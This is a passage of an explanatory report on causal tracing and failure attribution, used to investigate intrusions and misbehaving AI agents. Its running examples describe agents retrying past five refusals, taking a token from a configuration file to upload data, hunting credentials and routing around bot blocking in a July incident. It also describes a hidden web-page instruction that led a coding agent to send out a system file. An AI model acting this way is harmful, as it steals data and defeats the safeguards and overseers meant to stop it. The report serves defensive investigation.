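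PrioTracker gives an event higher priority if it is rare across the company's computers. It gives an event lower priority if many others branch off from it, because routine work often comes in large batches. In one of the team's examples, a thief copied a file to a second machine and uploaded it from there. The login on the second machine also set off a long series of routine commands. An ordinary tracer might spend minutes or hours on those commands before it reached the upload, whereas PrioTracker is meant to go to the upload first.

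PrioTracker assumes that the company's computers do similar work, so that rare events stand out, and that attacks involve rare events. Fang and colleagues object that it gives low priority to processes with many connections, so it can miss an attack that goes through a browser. This is a serious problem under a strict time limit. With unlimited time, PrioTracker should reach the same events as an ordinary trace, only in a different order.

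According to Oliver and colleagues, sorting alerts by their provenance can take more than a minute per alert. At that rate, processing one day's alerts from a network monitor that raises 24,000 a day would take at least 400 hours. Tracing is therefore more practical for the few alerts that remain after faster filtering.

### Scoring a whole path

An event can be common while the sequence it belongs to is rare. Unzipping a file is ordinary, but unzipping a file and then contacting a large number of machines isn't. Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *NODOZE*, therefore score whole paths through an alert, including what led to it and what followed. Each event has a source, a relation and a destination, such as a program, "sends to" and an address. The system calculates how normal the path is by multiplying four numbers for each event, and then multiplying the results for all the events:

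regularity = product of (IN × M × OUT × α) over all events in the path

anomaly score = 1 − regularity

M is the number of times this exact event has happened before, divided by the number of times the same source has had the same relation with any destination. If one in 100 of a program's past network messages went to a certain address, M for sending to that address is 0.01. IN describes the source and OUT describes the destination. For a process, IN is the share of days on which it gained no new incoming edges, and OUT is the share on which it gained no new outgoing edges. Files and connections get values according to their type. The last number, α, corrects for length, because long paths would otherwise look abnormal simply because they involve multiplying more numbers below 1.

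For example, the agent's upload in the twelve-line log and a nightly backup both read a configuration file, write an archive and send it to an outside address. The backup always uses the same address, while the agent's program sends to one it has rarely used. The values of M here are invented, and IN and OUT are 0.9 throughout to keep the arithmetic short.

| Event | M for the backup | M for the agent |
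|---|---|---|
| Read the configuration file | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Write the archive | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Send to the outside address | 1 | 0.01 |
| Anomaly score without α | 0.79 | 0.998 |
| Anomaly score with α = 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.99 |

For the backup, IN × OUT is 0.81 for each event, so the regularity without α is 0.81³ × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1, or about 0.21. The anomaly score is therefore 0.79, which is high for a harmless job. Setting α to 1.5 multiplies the regularity by 1.5³ and lowers the backup's score to 0.28. The agent's score barely changes, because its regularity is 100 times lower.

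If the agent's program had never sent anything to that address, M would be zero and the score would be 1, no matter how ordinary the other events were. This makes the method sensitive to a single new step. But two paths that each contain one new step get the same score, even if one is an attack and the other records a new employee's first day. An agent that writes new programs and contacts new sites as part of its normal work could produce many paths with this score.

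Hassan and colleagues tested the system on 364 alerts from 191 computers at NEC Labs America over five days. Fifty alerts came from attacks the team had simulated, and the other 314 were false. With its threshold set to keep all 50 true alerts, the system removed 84 per cent of the false ones, leaving about 50. The share of alerts that were true therefore rose from 14 to about 50 per cent.

That is a useful improvement, but it was easier to achieve because the team chose the threshold knowing which alerts were true, and because true alerts were unusually common in the test. Keeping every true alert and 16 per cent of the false ones multiplies the odds that an alert is true by about six. If only one alert in 1,000 were true before filtering, about one in 160 would be true afterwards.

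One of the simulated attacks is especially relevant to a campaign full of failures. An employee stole a company's designs with a script that also started many needless processes, to distract analysts with false alerts. The system still ranked the theft first, because nobody in the company had previously copied files into the upload folder and sent them outside in that way, while the decoys led only to common commands. An agent's failed attempts might be harder to push down the list if they included unusual commands.

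The method also works only if a detector raises an alert on the attack and at least one unusual event comes before or after that alert. Hassan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who use only sequences that are normal in the company. The July agents at times came fairly close to using only normal sequences, for example when they collected results through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform.

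### Labels, stages and weights

Besides rarity, a system can use labels to decide which edges matter. In *Sleuth*, these labels, or tags, spread along the edges of the graph. A file from an unknown internet address starts with an untrusted label, and a process that reads it becomes untrusted too. A second kind of label marks confidential data. The system can raise an alert when, for example, an untrusted process sends confidential data out. In the twelve-line log, it could raise one at line 12 if D was already labeled confidential and the agent untrusted.

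If labels only spread and never faded, they would soon cover most of a busy computer, which is another form of dependence explosion. A later system, MORSE, makes labels fade over time and as they pass through programs that show no sign of compromise. If a label lost half its strength at each such program, it would be down to about 3 per cent after five of them. This works well if those programs are harmless and attacks move quickly, but an attacker can exploit the fading by waiting or by getting ordinary programs to pass the data along. The results also depend on who assigns the first labels and how well. For example, if nobody has marked a token in a configuration file as confidential, sending it out of the computer won't raise an alert.

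Security experts often describe an intrusion as a sequence of stages that includes getting in, gaining more access, exploring the network and taking data. HOLMES, another system, uses rules to match groups of events to such stages and checks whether information flowed from one stage to the next in the provenance graph. A file download or a directory listing alone is weak evidence of an attack, but a connected series covering several stages is much stronger evidence. *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* (Hassan, Bates and Marino, 2020) addresses the closely related problem of the many false alarms raised by commercial tools that compare events with known attack behaviour.

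Stages also make the result easier to read, because an analyst sees "took data" instead of a list of file operations. But somebody has to write the rules, and they cover only behaviour the writer expected. An agent's methods might not fit them. The twelve-line attack, for example, has no break-in stage, because the agent is already on the server and the service accepts its token.

Fang and colleagues' DepImpact instead estimates how much each edge contributed to the result. It gives an edge more weight if its timing, the amount of data it carried and the number of connections at its ends suggest a close relation to the result. For example, if the result is a two-megabyte file, a download of about two megabytes is a better candidate than a reply of a few hundred bytes. DepImpact then passes scores backwards from the result, so that each node's score is a weighted sum of the scores of the nodes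 it affected. It ranks the graph's starting points by score, traces forward from the highest-ranked ones, and keeps only the part of the graph that appears in both the backward and forward traces.

The last step makes sense because an event on the path should be reachable from both ends. In one example attack, the backward trace had 3.3 million edges, and DepImpact kept 12, all part of the attack. In the team's comparison, NoDoze kept 37,251, partly because a harmless search program was rare in its records of normal behaviour.

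Data size is a less reliable guide when the important data is small. If the operating system recorded the twelve-line attack as one process, the reply containing D would be roughly the right size to explain the archive. The configuration file containing T might be tiny, and the agent read it well before the upload. Size and timing would then favour line 10 over line 4, even though the attack needed both lines. Fang and colleagues found that data size alone is often misleading, so they combine it with other features, but a stolen token could still get a low weight.

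### Possible influence and actual cause

In all of these methods, an edge still shows only possible influence. When a process reads a file, the operating system can record the read, but not whether the contents affected what the process did next. King and Chen carefully describe BackTracker's results as files and processes that "could have affected" the detection point. Hassan and colleagues write in their NoDoze paper that provenance "captures true causality, not merely correlations". That seems too strong, because they also explain that provenance graphs contain many false dependencies.

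An edge can be misleading even when the influence was real. King and Chen distinguish affecting something from controlling it. A program that lists the files in a shared folder is slightly affected by every program that ever created a file there. If BackTracker counted such links, its graphs would fill with events of little use to an attacker, so it focuses on events that give an attacker more control, such as changing a file's contents or starting a process.

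An event could have caused an alert without being part of the attack. The computer's start-up, for example, is a possible cause of almost everything that happens on it. *MINOS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines its target graph as the events that could have caused the alert and also belong to the attack. A provenance graph can help identify possible causes, but someone or something still has to judge which of them belong to the attack. MINOS uses language models for this.

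A missing edge doesn't prove that there was no influence. A person might read a password on one screen and type it into another computer. Programs can also pass information through side channels, such as the timing of their activity, which an ordinary log of file and network operations doesn't capture.

### Removing an action to see what changes

A *counterfactual test* checks whether the result would still have happened without a particular action. This is much closer to the definition of a decisive action than a graph edge is. In the twelve-line log, removing line 7 should make no difference, while removing line 4 should leave the agent without T and stop the upload.

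*Replay* is one way to run such a test. The system saves its state at regular intervals and records all unpredictable input from outside, such as network messages and keystrokes. Investigators can then replay the same events from a saved state. According to Lee and colleagues, some recovery systems can skip the part that an attack affected during replay. Replay can also provide detail that the original log lacked. King and Chen set up their test computers so that they could replay an intrusion instruction by instruction and record more about it afterwards.

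Suppose an investigator has only the one-process trace of the twelve-line log. Replaying the log twelve times, with a different line removed each time, should show that four of the lines were necessary. One more replay with the other eight lines removed should show that those four were enough.

A replay can wrongly make line 4 look unnecessary, though. Line 10 contains T because the agent copied it from the result of line 4. If the investigator removes line 4 and repeats the other commands exactly as written, line 10 still contains T and still works. To avoid this error, the investigator has to make line 10 use whatever line 4 returns, which requires finding the link between them first.

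The investigator also has to decide whether to let the agent choose its actions again. If the model runs again without line 1, it may never find the configuration file, and the upload may never happen. The successful path leaves out such influences on the agent's choices, so a test of that path should keep the agent's other actions the same.

Removing one action at a time can fail when an agent has two ways to get the same thing, as with the configuration file it read twice. Neither reading would seem to matter, and the investigator would have to remove both to see that the agent needed at least one. A provenance graph helps because it can show both readings as possible sources of T, which helps the investigator choose which actions to remove together. A long log has far too many combinations to try them all.

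Some research removes edges from the graph rather than actions from a replay. *Cutting the Fuse* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes ProvX, a system that takes a graph a detector has flagged as malicious and looks for the smallest set of edges whose removal changes the verdict. In one example, the detector stopped flagging the graph only when ProvX removed two edges together. These edges led from a malicious browser extension to a command shell and to a program that contacted the attacker's server.

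This shows what the detector relied on, which may differ from what the attack relied on. If the detector had learned to react to the five refusals in the twelve-line log, removing them might change its verdict, although the upload would still have happened. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a changed verdict doesn't prove that blocking the same events would stop a real attack. On average, the suggested removals changed the verdict in about 46 per cent of cases. An analyst could still use the list to decide which events to examine first.

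A true replay is often impossible when an attack involves other people's computers. In the twelve-line log, the service runs on another machine, so a recording contains its reply to the request with T but not how it would have replied without T. The five earlier refusals suggest that it would have refused. To test this kind of question, an investigator would generally need a working copy of the service as it was at the time, or the cooperation of its owner.

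## How well does causal tracing work on real machines?

Researchers usually test programs that search provenance graphs on recordings of staged attacks. Most of these recordings come from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its Transparent Computing programme aimed to show how the parts of a computer system affect one another, so that defenders could spot slow, careful intruders. *DARPA Transparent Computing Program Data Release* (Keromytis, 2018) describes the April 2018 exercise that produced the E3 dataset. Five recording systems were to run on separate machines. Scripts generated ordinary activity throughout, and an attack team worked from about 9 am to 5 pm on weekdays. The release includes a written account of the attacks and a warning that the data is "practically guaranteed to be imperfect".

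A second dataset, OpTC, came from a 2019 trial that tested whether the technology could handle 1,000 Windows machines. According to DARPA's *Operationally Transparent Cyber (OpTC)*, programs on these machines edited documents, exchanged emails and browsed websites, and attackers broke into randomly chosen machines over three days. In *Analyzing the Usefulness of the DARPA OpTC Dataset in Cyber Threat Detection*, Anjum, Iqbal and Hamelin (2021) counted 17.4 billion events, of which 292,367 were malicious. This is about 17 in a million, close to the 20 in a million that Axelsson had imagined. Some events have wrong identifiers, which Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud have partly corrected in *Corrected version of the DARPA OpTC dataset*.

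### Why scores on these recordings run high

The attacks in these recordings are suitably rare, but the ordinary activity is too regular. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2025) tested several detectors on the DARPA sets and two others. It found that scripted activity makes harmless events much easier to recognise, and that conspicuous attacks make harmful events easier to catch. In Cadets, one of the E3 recordings, nearly 225,000 processes share only 130 command lines. *Xanthus* (2020) reports an unsuccessful request to DARPA for the scripts that generated the ordinary activity.

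Loose labelling can raise scores further. *ORCHID* (2024) notes that DARPA described the Transparent Computing attacks in prose and didn't label individual events, so each research team has had to decide what counts as malicious. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes three common shortcuts: labelling everything within two steps of a known attack node, labelling whole batches of events, and labelling everything that descends from the attack's starting point. All three label harmless activity as malicious, so a detector that flags it gets credit for finding the attack. When Bilot, Pasquier and their colleagues checked the records by hand, they found only 41 to 123 malicious nodes per dataset, where earlier work had labelled thousands.

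### Five detectors on a company's machines

*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading detectors on records from a working company. The records came from two security services, one with about 5,000 Windows users and the other with about 10,000 Linux users. Each detector learns what normal activity looks like from earlier records and flags whatever differs from it. The team, from Tsinghua University, Tencent and Peking University, kept the published code and default settings, except that they adapted Kairos to flag single nodes. They ran each test ten times and averaged the results.

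During ordinary work in E3, over 96 per cent of processes had less than a fifth of their log entries marked as unfamiliar. On a real machine, the figure was about 65 per cent, and about one process in five had only unfamiliar entries.

The table gives each detector's AUROC. Guessing would score 0.5, and a detector that scores lower tends to rank the attack as more normal than ordinary work. The test machines in the first five rows were sandboxes where the researchers launched their own attacks.

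| Attack on | Normal activity learned from | Magic | Flash | Orthrus | Kairos | Nodlink | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows test machine | The same machine | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Windows test machine | A real user's Windows machine | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Windows test machine | The Linux test machine | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
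| Linux test machine | The same machine | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Linux test machine | The Windows test machine | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Real cloud server (mining) | The same server, previous four days | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Real Windows machine (data theft) | The same machine, four days | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.57 |

Xiao and colleagues report that the average fell by 27 percentage points on a different host, from 0.87 to 0.60, and by 38 points on a different platform, from 0.87 to 0.49. The second figure covers only one direction of transfer. On average, detectors trained on Windows did better on the Linux machine than those trained on Linux. The researchers suggest that the detectors learned more from the Windows records because they were more varied. A company can't assume that a detector will transfer between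 machines, but training it on the machine it will monitor doesn't guarantee a good result either.

The first real attack had used more than 2,000 cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. The attackers got in through a weak database password, disguised their program as a normal part of the database and encoded their commands to hide what they did. The second was an information theft in which the attacker got into the machine before anyone installed a detector, so the records of "normal" activity included the attack.

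Nodlink raised the averages to 0.61 and 0.57. The other four average 0.53 and 0.48, about what guessing would give. Nodlink did well because it analyses the text of commands closely, and the encoded commands in the mining attack were unusual. It also detected the theft, even though the records it had learned from contained that attack, because the attack was rare in them. When the researchers replaced those records with clean ones from the Windows test machine, Nodlink's score fell from 0.94 to 0.55, so familiar records were more useful to it even with an attack in them.

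The researchers also ran the detectors for a week on a machine that was not under attack but whose activity changed every day. Magic, Flash and Nodlink each had a false-positive rate above 23 per cent, while Kairos stayed below 12 per cent and Orthrus below 1 per cent. About half of the false positives from Magic and Flash came from activity that had occurred before, but rarely, such as a Windows process running over 2,000 small scripts to collect hardware information. Others came from new activity, such as a user downloading many images during an online meeting. Nodlink's false positives came mostly from changes in file names, command lines and addresses.

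This is good evidence that high scores on DARPA's recordings don't carry over automatically, but it doesn't show what score is typical in industry. The data comes from one company, which can't share it. The team chose only a handful of machines from the pool of 15,000 users, and picked the last one because its activity kept changing. They also found the real attacks with a detector based on hand-written rules, so the data leaves out attacks that such rules miss.

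### What an analyst would receive

At their default thresholds, Kairos and Orthrus would leave an analyst with very different work, although both appear to succeed in the first row of the table. The Windows test machine had 44 malicious nodes and 23,573 harmless ones.

| Detector | Malicious nodes found | False ones | Precision | Reading time at half a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos | 42 of 44 | 2,821 | 1.5% | About 24 hours |
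| Orthrus | 1 of 44 | About 3 | 26% | About 2 minutes |

Kairos flags almost the whole attack, but the analyst must sort through 67 false nodes for every true one. Orthrus flags few enough nodes to check quickly, but only one of them is part of the attack. That may be enough if the node is well connected to the other 43 malicious nodes and the analyst can trace from it. But such a cautious detector can miss an attack entirely, as Orthrus did in the information theft, where it flagged none of the 16 malicious nodes.

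The comparison is a little unfair to Kairos. Its designers meant it to flag whole stretches of activity and then condense them into a compact summary of the attack, according to *Kairos* (2023). Xiao and colleagues instead had it flag individual nodes to compare it with the others. An analyst using the original version might have less to read.

AUROC conceals this kind of difference, because when attacks are rare, a detector can rank most attack items above most harmless ones and still fill the top of its list with false alerts. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* gives an extreme case. On an E3 recording called Trace, Magic had an AUROC of 0.997 but an average precision of 0.006. (Average precision is the precision at each point in the ranking where an attack process appears, averaged over all of them.)

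### Grouping false alerts by behaviour

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to filter the detector's alerts for false positives. It describes each flagged process by the files, programs and connections it used, giving more weight to those that few other processes used. It then groups processes that behaved alike and treats every process in a group of more than 20 as a false positive, on the assumption that attacks are rare.

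On the machine whose activity kept changing, this cut Nodlink's false-positive rate from about 25 to about 10 per cent. There were about a third as many groups as false positives, so an analyst who read one process from each group, instead of every process, would save about two-thirds of the work.

Reading one process per group seems much safer than discarding the large groups, because some attacks repeat themselves. In the mining attack, Nodlink flagged 27,329 malicious nodes that came from only 112 distinct entities, because the same program ran repeatedly and each run became a new node. If those runs behaved alike, the filter could discard the attack as routine. The same could happen with an AI agent that retries one technique hundreds of times. Xiao and colleagues tested the filter only on Nodlink, and their results show how many false positives it removed but not how many true positives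 it would lose.

### How much the simple methods can do

A year earlier, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had reached a similarly harsh verdict in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*. They rebuilt eight leading detectors in one framework, tuned them all in the same way and tested them on DARPA's own recordings. They concluded that the systems were "not viable for practical deployment". The nine faults they identified included alerts covering thousands of items, thresholds set by hand, results that changed between identical runs, and systems that had learned from the data used to test them.

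They then built a much simpler detector, Velox. It reads the text attached to the two nodes an edge connects, such as a command line and a file path, and predicts what kind of event links them. If the prediction is badly wrong, it flags the nodes. On the Cadets recording, only Velox and Orthrus found all three attacks with high precision, and Velox needed much less time and memory. Bilot and Pasquier say this could mean that complex models are unnecessary, or that the recordings are too easy to show what such models can do.

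The 2026 retest in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions* supports the second explanation, at least in part. It compared Velox, Orthrus, Magic and a new model, Theseus, with an *allowlist* that flags any program whose name or path didn't appear during training. At the chosen thresholds, this crude rule had the best F1 score on all four E3 recordings. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are.) On the Theia recording, its scores imply that it found about 60 per cent of the attack processes, with a precision of 18 per cent. On Cadets, its F1 was only 0.021, though still the highest of the methods compared.

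An allowlist would miss an attacker who used only programs already on the machine, and it would raise constant alerts on a machine where new programs appear every day. A richer model such as Theseus can still help. On Theia, which has the most complete text fields of the four recordings, Theseus ranked the attack processes far better than the other learned detectors did. With a lower threshold, it also beat the allowlist.

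In the same retest, Velox's alerts on Cadets were very useful for deciding whether to investigate, but much less useful for reconstructing the attack. About 88 per cent of the alerts were correct, but Velox's F1 score of 0.007 implies that it found less than 1 per cent of the attack processes. Bilot and Pasquier argue that a practical detector should find every attack with few false alerts, even if it misses most of the nodes involved. That makes sense if something else can recover the missing nodes.

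### Starting from a confirmed effect

Defenders of causal tracing can fairly reply that these tests mostly measure detection, which is harder than investigation. A detector must decide whether a day's records contain an attack. An investigator who has confirmed an upload needs only the events that could have led to it. The trace would leave out the hardware scripts and the meeting images, however unusual, unless they were connected to the upload. Plain backward tracing also doesn't need to learn what is normal, so the falls in performance between machines don't apply to it. They could still affect tracing methods that use rarity to decide which edges to follow first.

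Researchers have long treated detection and investigation as separate tasks. *SoK*, a 2023 survey by Inam, Chen and colleagues, puts them in different layers of its description of the field. The survey also tested eight ways of shrinking logs. The most aggressive removed 87.3 per cent of the data, but heavy reduction could make anomaly detection worse. *Are we there yet?*, by Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), reported that industry experts rated provenance tools above conventional ones. These ratings show how useful the experts thought the tools were, but they don't measure how well an analyst can reconstruct an attack.

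Some direct evidence shows that logs can support an investigation after an attack. Bates and Hassan (2019), in *Can Data Provenance Put an End to the Data Breach?*, point out that the logs at Equifax, the US credit agency, were enough to reconstruct its intrusion and estimate the damage accurately. The defenders had the evidence but hadn't responded to it in time. This is a strong example because the company and the attack were real, but it shows only that the records were sufficient, not that an automatic trace would have found the path.

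Other evidence comes from DARPA's recordings. Orthrus can optionally run a second stage that traces outwards from the nodes it has flagged, which Bilot and Pasquier report recovered more of each attack while adding few false positives. Wu and colleagues report that ProvX, which looks for the edges behind a detector's verdict, found at best just over 70 per cent of the known attack steps inside alerts that a detector had already raised. Fang and colleagues also started from a known result when they reduced 3.3 million edges to 12.

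The labels in the 2026 retest came from tracing. They mark the processes that appear both in a forward trace from the attack's known causes and in a backward trace from its known effects. This suggests that tracing can produce a usable path when somebody knows both the causes and the effects, but an investigator usually knows only the effects. The labels are also a poor independent test of tracing, because a tracer that followed the same rules would score well even if the rules were wrong.

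Real records make tracing harder. Chittal (2026) found that tracing is still possible with the records that commercial security products keep on Windows, but that it produces more false dependencies. This is partly because these products may record when a program starts using a file, but not each read and write or when the access ends. Investigators then have to assume that data could have moved at any time after the start. Records can also miss real dependencies. In the Trace recording, 59 per cent of events couldn't be linked to a process, file or network connection at both ends, so the usual graph leaves them out. If one of those events was a decisive action, the trace could stop short.

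Even a perfect tracer can't go back further than the log does. In the information theft that Xiao and colleagues studied, the attacker got in before recording began, so an investigator could trace the stolen data back to the program that sent it, but not find out how the attacker got in.

Evidence on time saved is weaker still. Bilot and Pasquier define the quality of a detector's output by the effort an analyst must spend on it, but in their tests they count nodes. Xiao and colleagues also count nodes and groups instead of timing analysts. The choice of unit can greatly change the apparent workload. In the mining attack, Nodlink flagged 67,146 nodes, true and false, which would take about 560 hours to read at half a minute each. Those nodes came from 433 distinct entities, which would take under four hours to read at the same rate.

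NoDoze removed about 264 of 314 false alerts over five days at NEC Labs. By similar arithmetic, this would have saved analysts roughly 88 hours if each alert took 20 minutes to investigate, but less than nine hours if each took two.

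## Does causal tracing carry over to language-model agents?

The graphs in the last two sections follow information between programs, files and network connections, but an AI agent adds a link that they don't contain. When an agent reads a file and later sends a request, the two actions are often connected through the model's *context*, the text the model has received so far in the run. Before each step, the agent's software sends this text to the model, usually over an encrypted connection, and gets the next action back. The operating system can record that the exchange took place, but not the text or which part of it the model used.

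In the twelve-line log, an investigator with the transcript can find the link from line 4 to line 10 by searching for the token T. This works because tokens are long and random. The search would miss T if the agent had encoded it first, and a search for a short, common word such as "admin" would find many false links.

Now suppose the refusal on line 9 named the software the service runs. The agent learned in training how to present a token to that software, and it presents T that way on line 10. Line 10 doesn't contain the software's name, so there is no string to match between the two lines. But without the refusal, the agent might have presented T the wrong way or not tried it at all.

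A failed action can therefore be a cause, and a trace that drops all failures can lose part of the explanation. Line 9 still isn't on the successful path, because that path leaves out influences on the agent's choices. But a test that let the agent choose again without having seen the refusal might show that line 9 was as necessary as line 4.

The successful path therefore explains fully how the harm happened on the machines, but only partly why the agent found that route. An investigator should report the path and separately list the failed attempts that helped the agent find it, because the two can lead to different repairs. Cancelling T closes this path, while removing the software's name from the refusal might slow down the next agent, which could hold a different token.

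Informative failures helped shape the July attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, the search for Hugging Face credentials seems to have started on 9 July, when an agent found a dataset it couldn't open without approval and asked other agents whether they had credentials. After one of them found some, Hugging Face rejected some requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server, and agents began looking for ways around this. None of these refusals exposed any data, but they help explain why the agents needed credentials and why they sent requests through the launchpad.

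Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, treat what an agent read as one possible cause of an incident, alongside its training and its errors of judgement. They want investigators to have the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. A mention of the refusal in the reasoning before line 10 would be good evidence for the link, but the link may exist without one, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influenced it.

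### Recording what the model read

One approach adds the model's prompts and responses to the provenance graph. W3C PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, describes the origin of data using three kinds of node: data, activities, and the people or programs responsible for them. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds nodes for AI agents, their tool calls, each call to a model, and the prompt and response. Programmers mark each tool in the agent's code and send model calls through a wrapper, which saves the prompt, the response and the model's settings. An investigator can then trace a decision back through the graph to the tool call that produced it, and from there to the prompt and the data.

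Souza and colleagues demonstrated this on a workflow that imitates metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. In the workflow, an agent chooses the settings for each layer. They give five example queries, such as which prompt led to a surprising decision and which later decisions it affected. The examples show that the graph can be used to answer such questions, but they didn't measure how often a trace leads to the true cause.

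The example also shows how dependence explosion can return. Each layer's decision uses the previous one, so a trace from layer 1,000 leads back through 999 earlier decisions. The graph records that the model received a prompt, but not which part of the prompt affected its decision.

PROV-AGENT also depends on the agent's own software to report each tool call. If the agent runs a script that starts other programs, the record may contain only the first command. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, watch from outside instead. Their system captures the text exchanged with the model at the point where the computer encrypts or decrypts it, and records the programs, files and connections that the agent uses. It joins the two records with three kinds of evidence:

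- **Descent:** the agent's process started the program, directly or through other programs.
- **Time:** the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response.
- **Copied text:** a file name, web address or command in the response appears again in the event.

In one test, a web page contained hidden instructions that led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence and merged 521 events into 37, and a second language model identified an attack from the result. In three ordinary programming tasks, the monitoring slowed the agent by an average of 2.9 per cent. This small slowdown is encouraging, but a handful of case studies are too few to measure how often the system joins the wrong events or misses a link. For example, a program that the agent schedules for the next day would fall outside the time window.

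For line 10 of the example, either system could save the prompt that the model received just before it chose to use T. That prompt would contain the results of lines 1 to 9, so it would prove that the model had seen the refusal on line 9, but also that it had seen the directory listing on line 1.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, try to fill this gap by having a language model identify which earlier step each step used, and how. Their system turns the answers into a graph. In one of their cases, an agent retrieved a table of films, another agent overlooked a film when comparing two rankings, and a later step gave the resulting wrong count. The graph connected all three steps, and the system attributed the failure to the comparison, as human annotators had. The graph's edges could represent what an agent learned from a refusal as easily as a token it copied. However, the edges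 are a model's judgements about influence, so an investigator needs to know how often they are right.

### Finding the step that decided the outcome

Most of the evidence on this question comes from research into why agents fail at ordinary tasks. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one. If there are several, the earliest is used. An overseer can adapt this method by looking for the earliest choice that, if changed, would have prevented the harm. In the twelve-line log, that choice might be line 4. This is a useful place to start, but it identifies only one step, and the successful path has four.

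Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. The best automatic methods named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent. Naming the agent is much easier because there are only a few to choose from. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a judge based on GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 per cent of one group of these runs and the right step in 6.9 per cent.

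Scores have since risen. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) describes FAMAS, which compares repeated executions of the same task. Two larger benchmarks have also appeared. According to *ReCast* (2026), the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro come from inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 much longer runs that failed without any inserted error.

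| Benchmark | Average steps per run | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 22 | Best of the first methods, 2025 | 14.2% |
| Who&When | 22 | FAMAS, 2025 | 29.4% |
| Who&When | 22 | DeFA, 2026, with three models | 48.9–52.7% |
| Who&When Pro (300 text runs) | 7.5 in the full set | DeFA, 2026, with three models | 76.3–80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 | The benchmark team's own method, 2026 | 24.1% |

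Organising the evidence seems to help a great deal on Who&When, and the progress there isn't due only to better models. When Deng and colleagues gave the same three models a whole log and asked for the decisive step in one go, the models were right in only 15 to 18 per cent of cases. The researchers also found that accuracy fell when they removed the links showing how errors spread.

The scores of nearly 80 per cent on Who&When Pro are less impressive than they look, because inserted errors can evidently leave traces in the wording that natural errors wouldn't. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that reads the reasoning for one step at a time and can't compare steps. It still found 95 to 100 per cent of the inserted errors in the two agent systems that record reasoning. On a different benchmark, a similar classifier found 66 per cent of inserted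 errors but only 20 per cent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48 per cent of the inserted errors and 55 per cent of the natural ones.

LongRCA Bench is the closest of the three to a long investigation. Its decisive errors typically came 48 steps before the end of the run, and the best method came within five steps of them in 37.4 per cent of cases. The labels are uncertain, though. Before experts settled the disagreements, two annotators labelling the same run chose the same step in 40.3 per cent of pairs and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1 per cent. All these runs are failures at tasks such as planning a trip or fixing software, so none of the scores measures how well the methods would find the decisive actions in an attack.

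### Replaying a run with one step changed

A decisive error is defined by what would have happened after a correction, but most of these methods estimate that from the transcript without carrying out the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that these estimates can't separate a cause from something that merely occurred in the same run. They want investigators to restore the state before the step, change only the proposed cause, and let the agent continue.

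*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) introduces a benchmark that does something close to this. Agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds and send emails. When a run fails, another model chooses one step and a replacement action. The system restores the shop to its state before that step and carries out the replacement. The original agent then continues from there in five separate runs. The score is the share of these continuations that succeed, minus the share that succeed when the agent's original action is replayed in the same way.

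The subtraction matters because agents behave differently from one attempt to the next. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from a random step without correcting anything, 27.7 per cent of the continuations succeeded. An investigator who changed a step and saw the failure disappear could easily credit the change with a recovery that would have happened anyway. With such recoveries subtracted, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures, but none of the differences between the models was statistically reliable.

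These replays also show that a run may not have one decisive step. In one case, an agent failed to send a customer a complete email. Replacing the email at step 43 led to success in up to five of five continuations, compared with one of five for the original action. Making the agent look up an order at step 34 led to success in three of five, compared with none for the original action. A benchmark that labels only one step per run as decisive would have counted one of these two steps as a wrong answer.

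Replay takes a lot of computation because each tested step needs ten continuations, five with the change and five without. Testing every step of an average run in this benchmark would take 660 continuations. Testing every action in the July log would take more than 176,000, some of them days long. Five continuations per condition still give only a rough estimate. If all five fail, the true chance of success could be about 45 per cent. In practice, an investigator would need a trace or a model's judgement to choose a few steps to replay.

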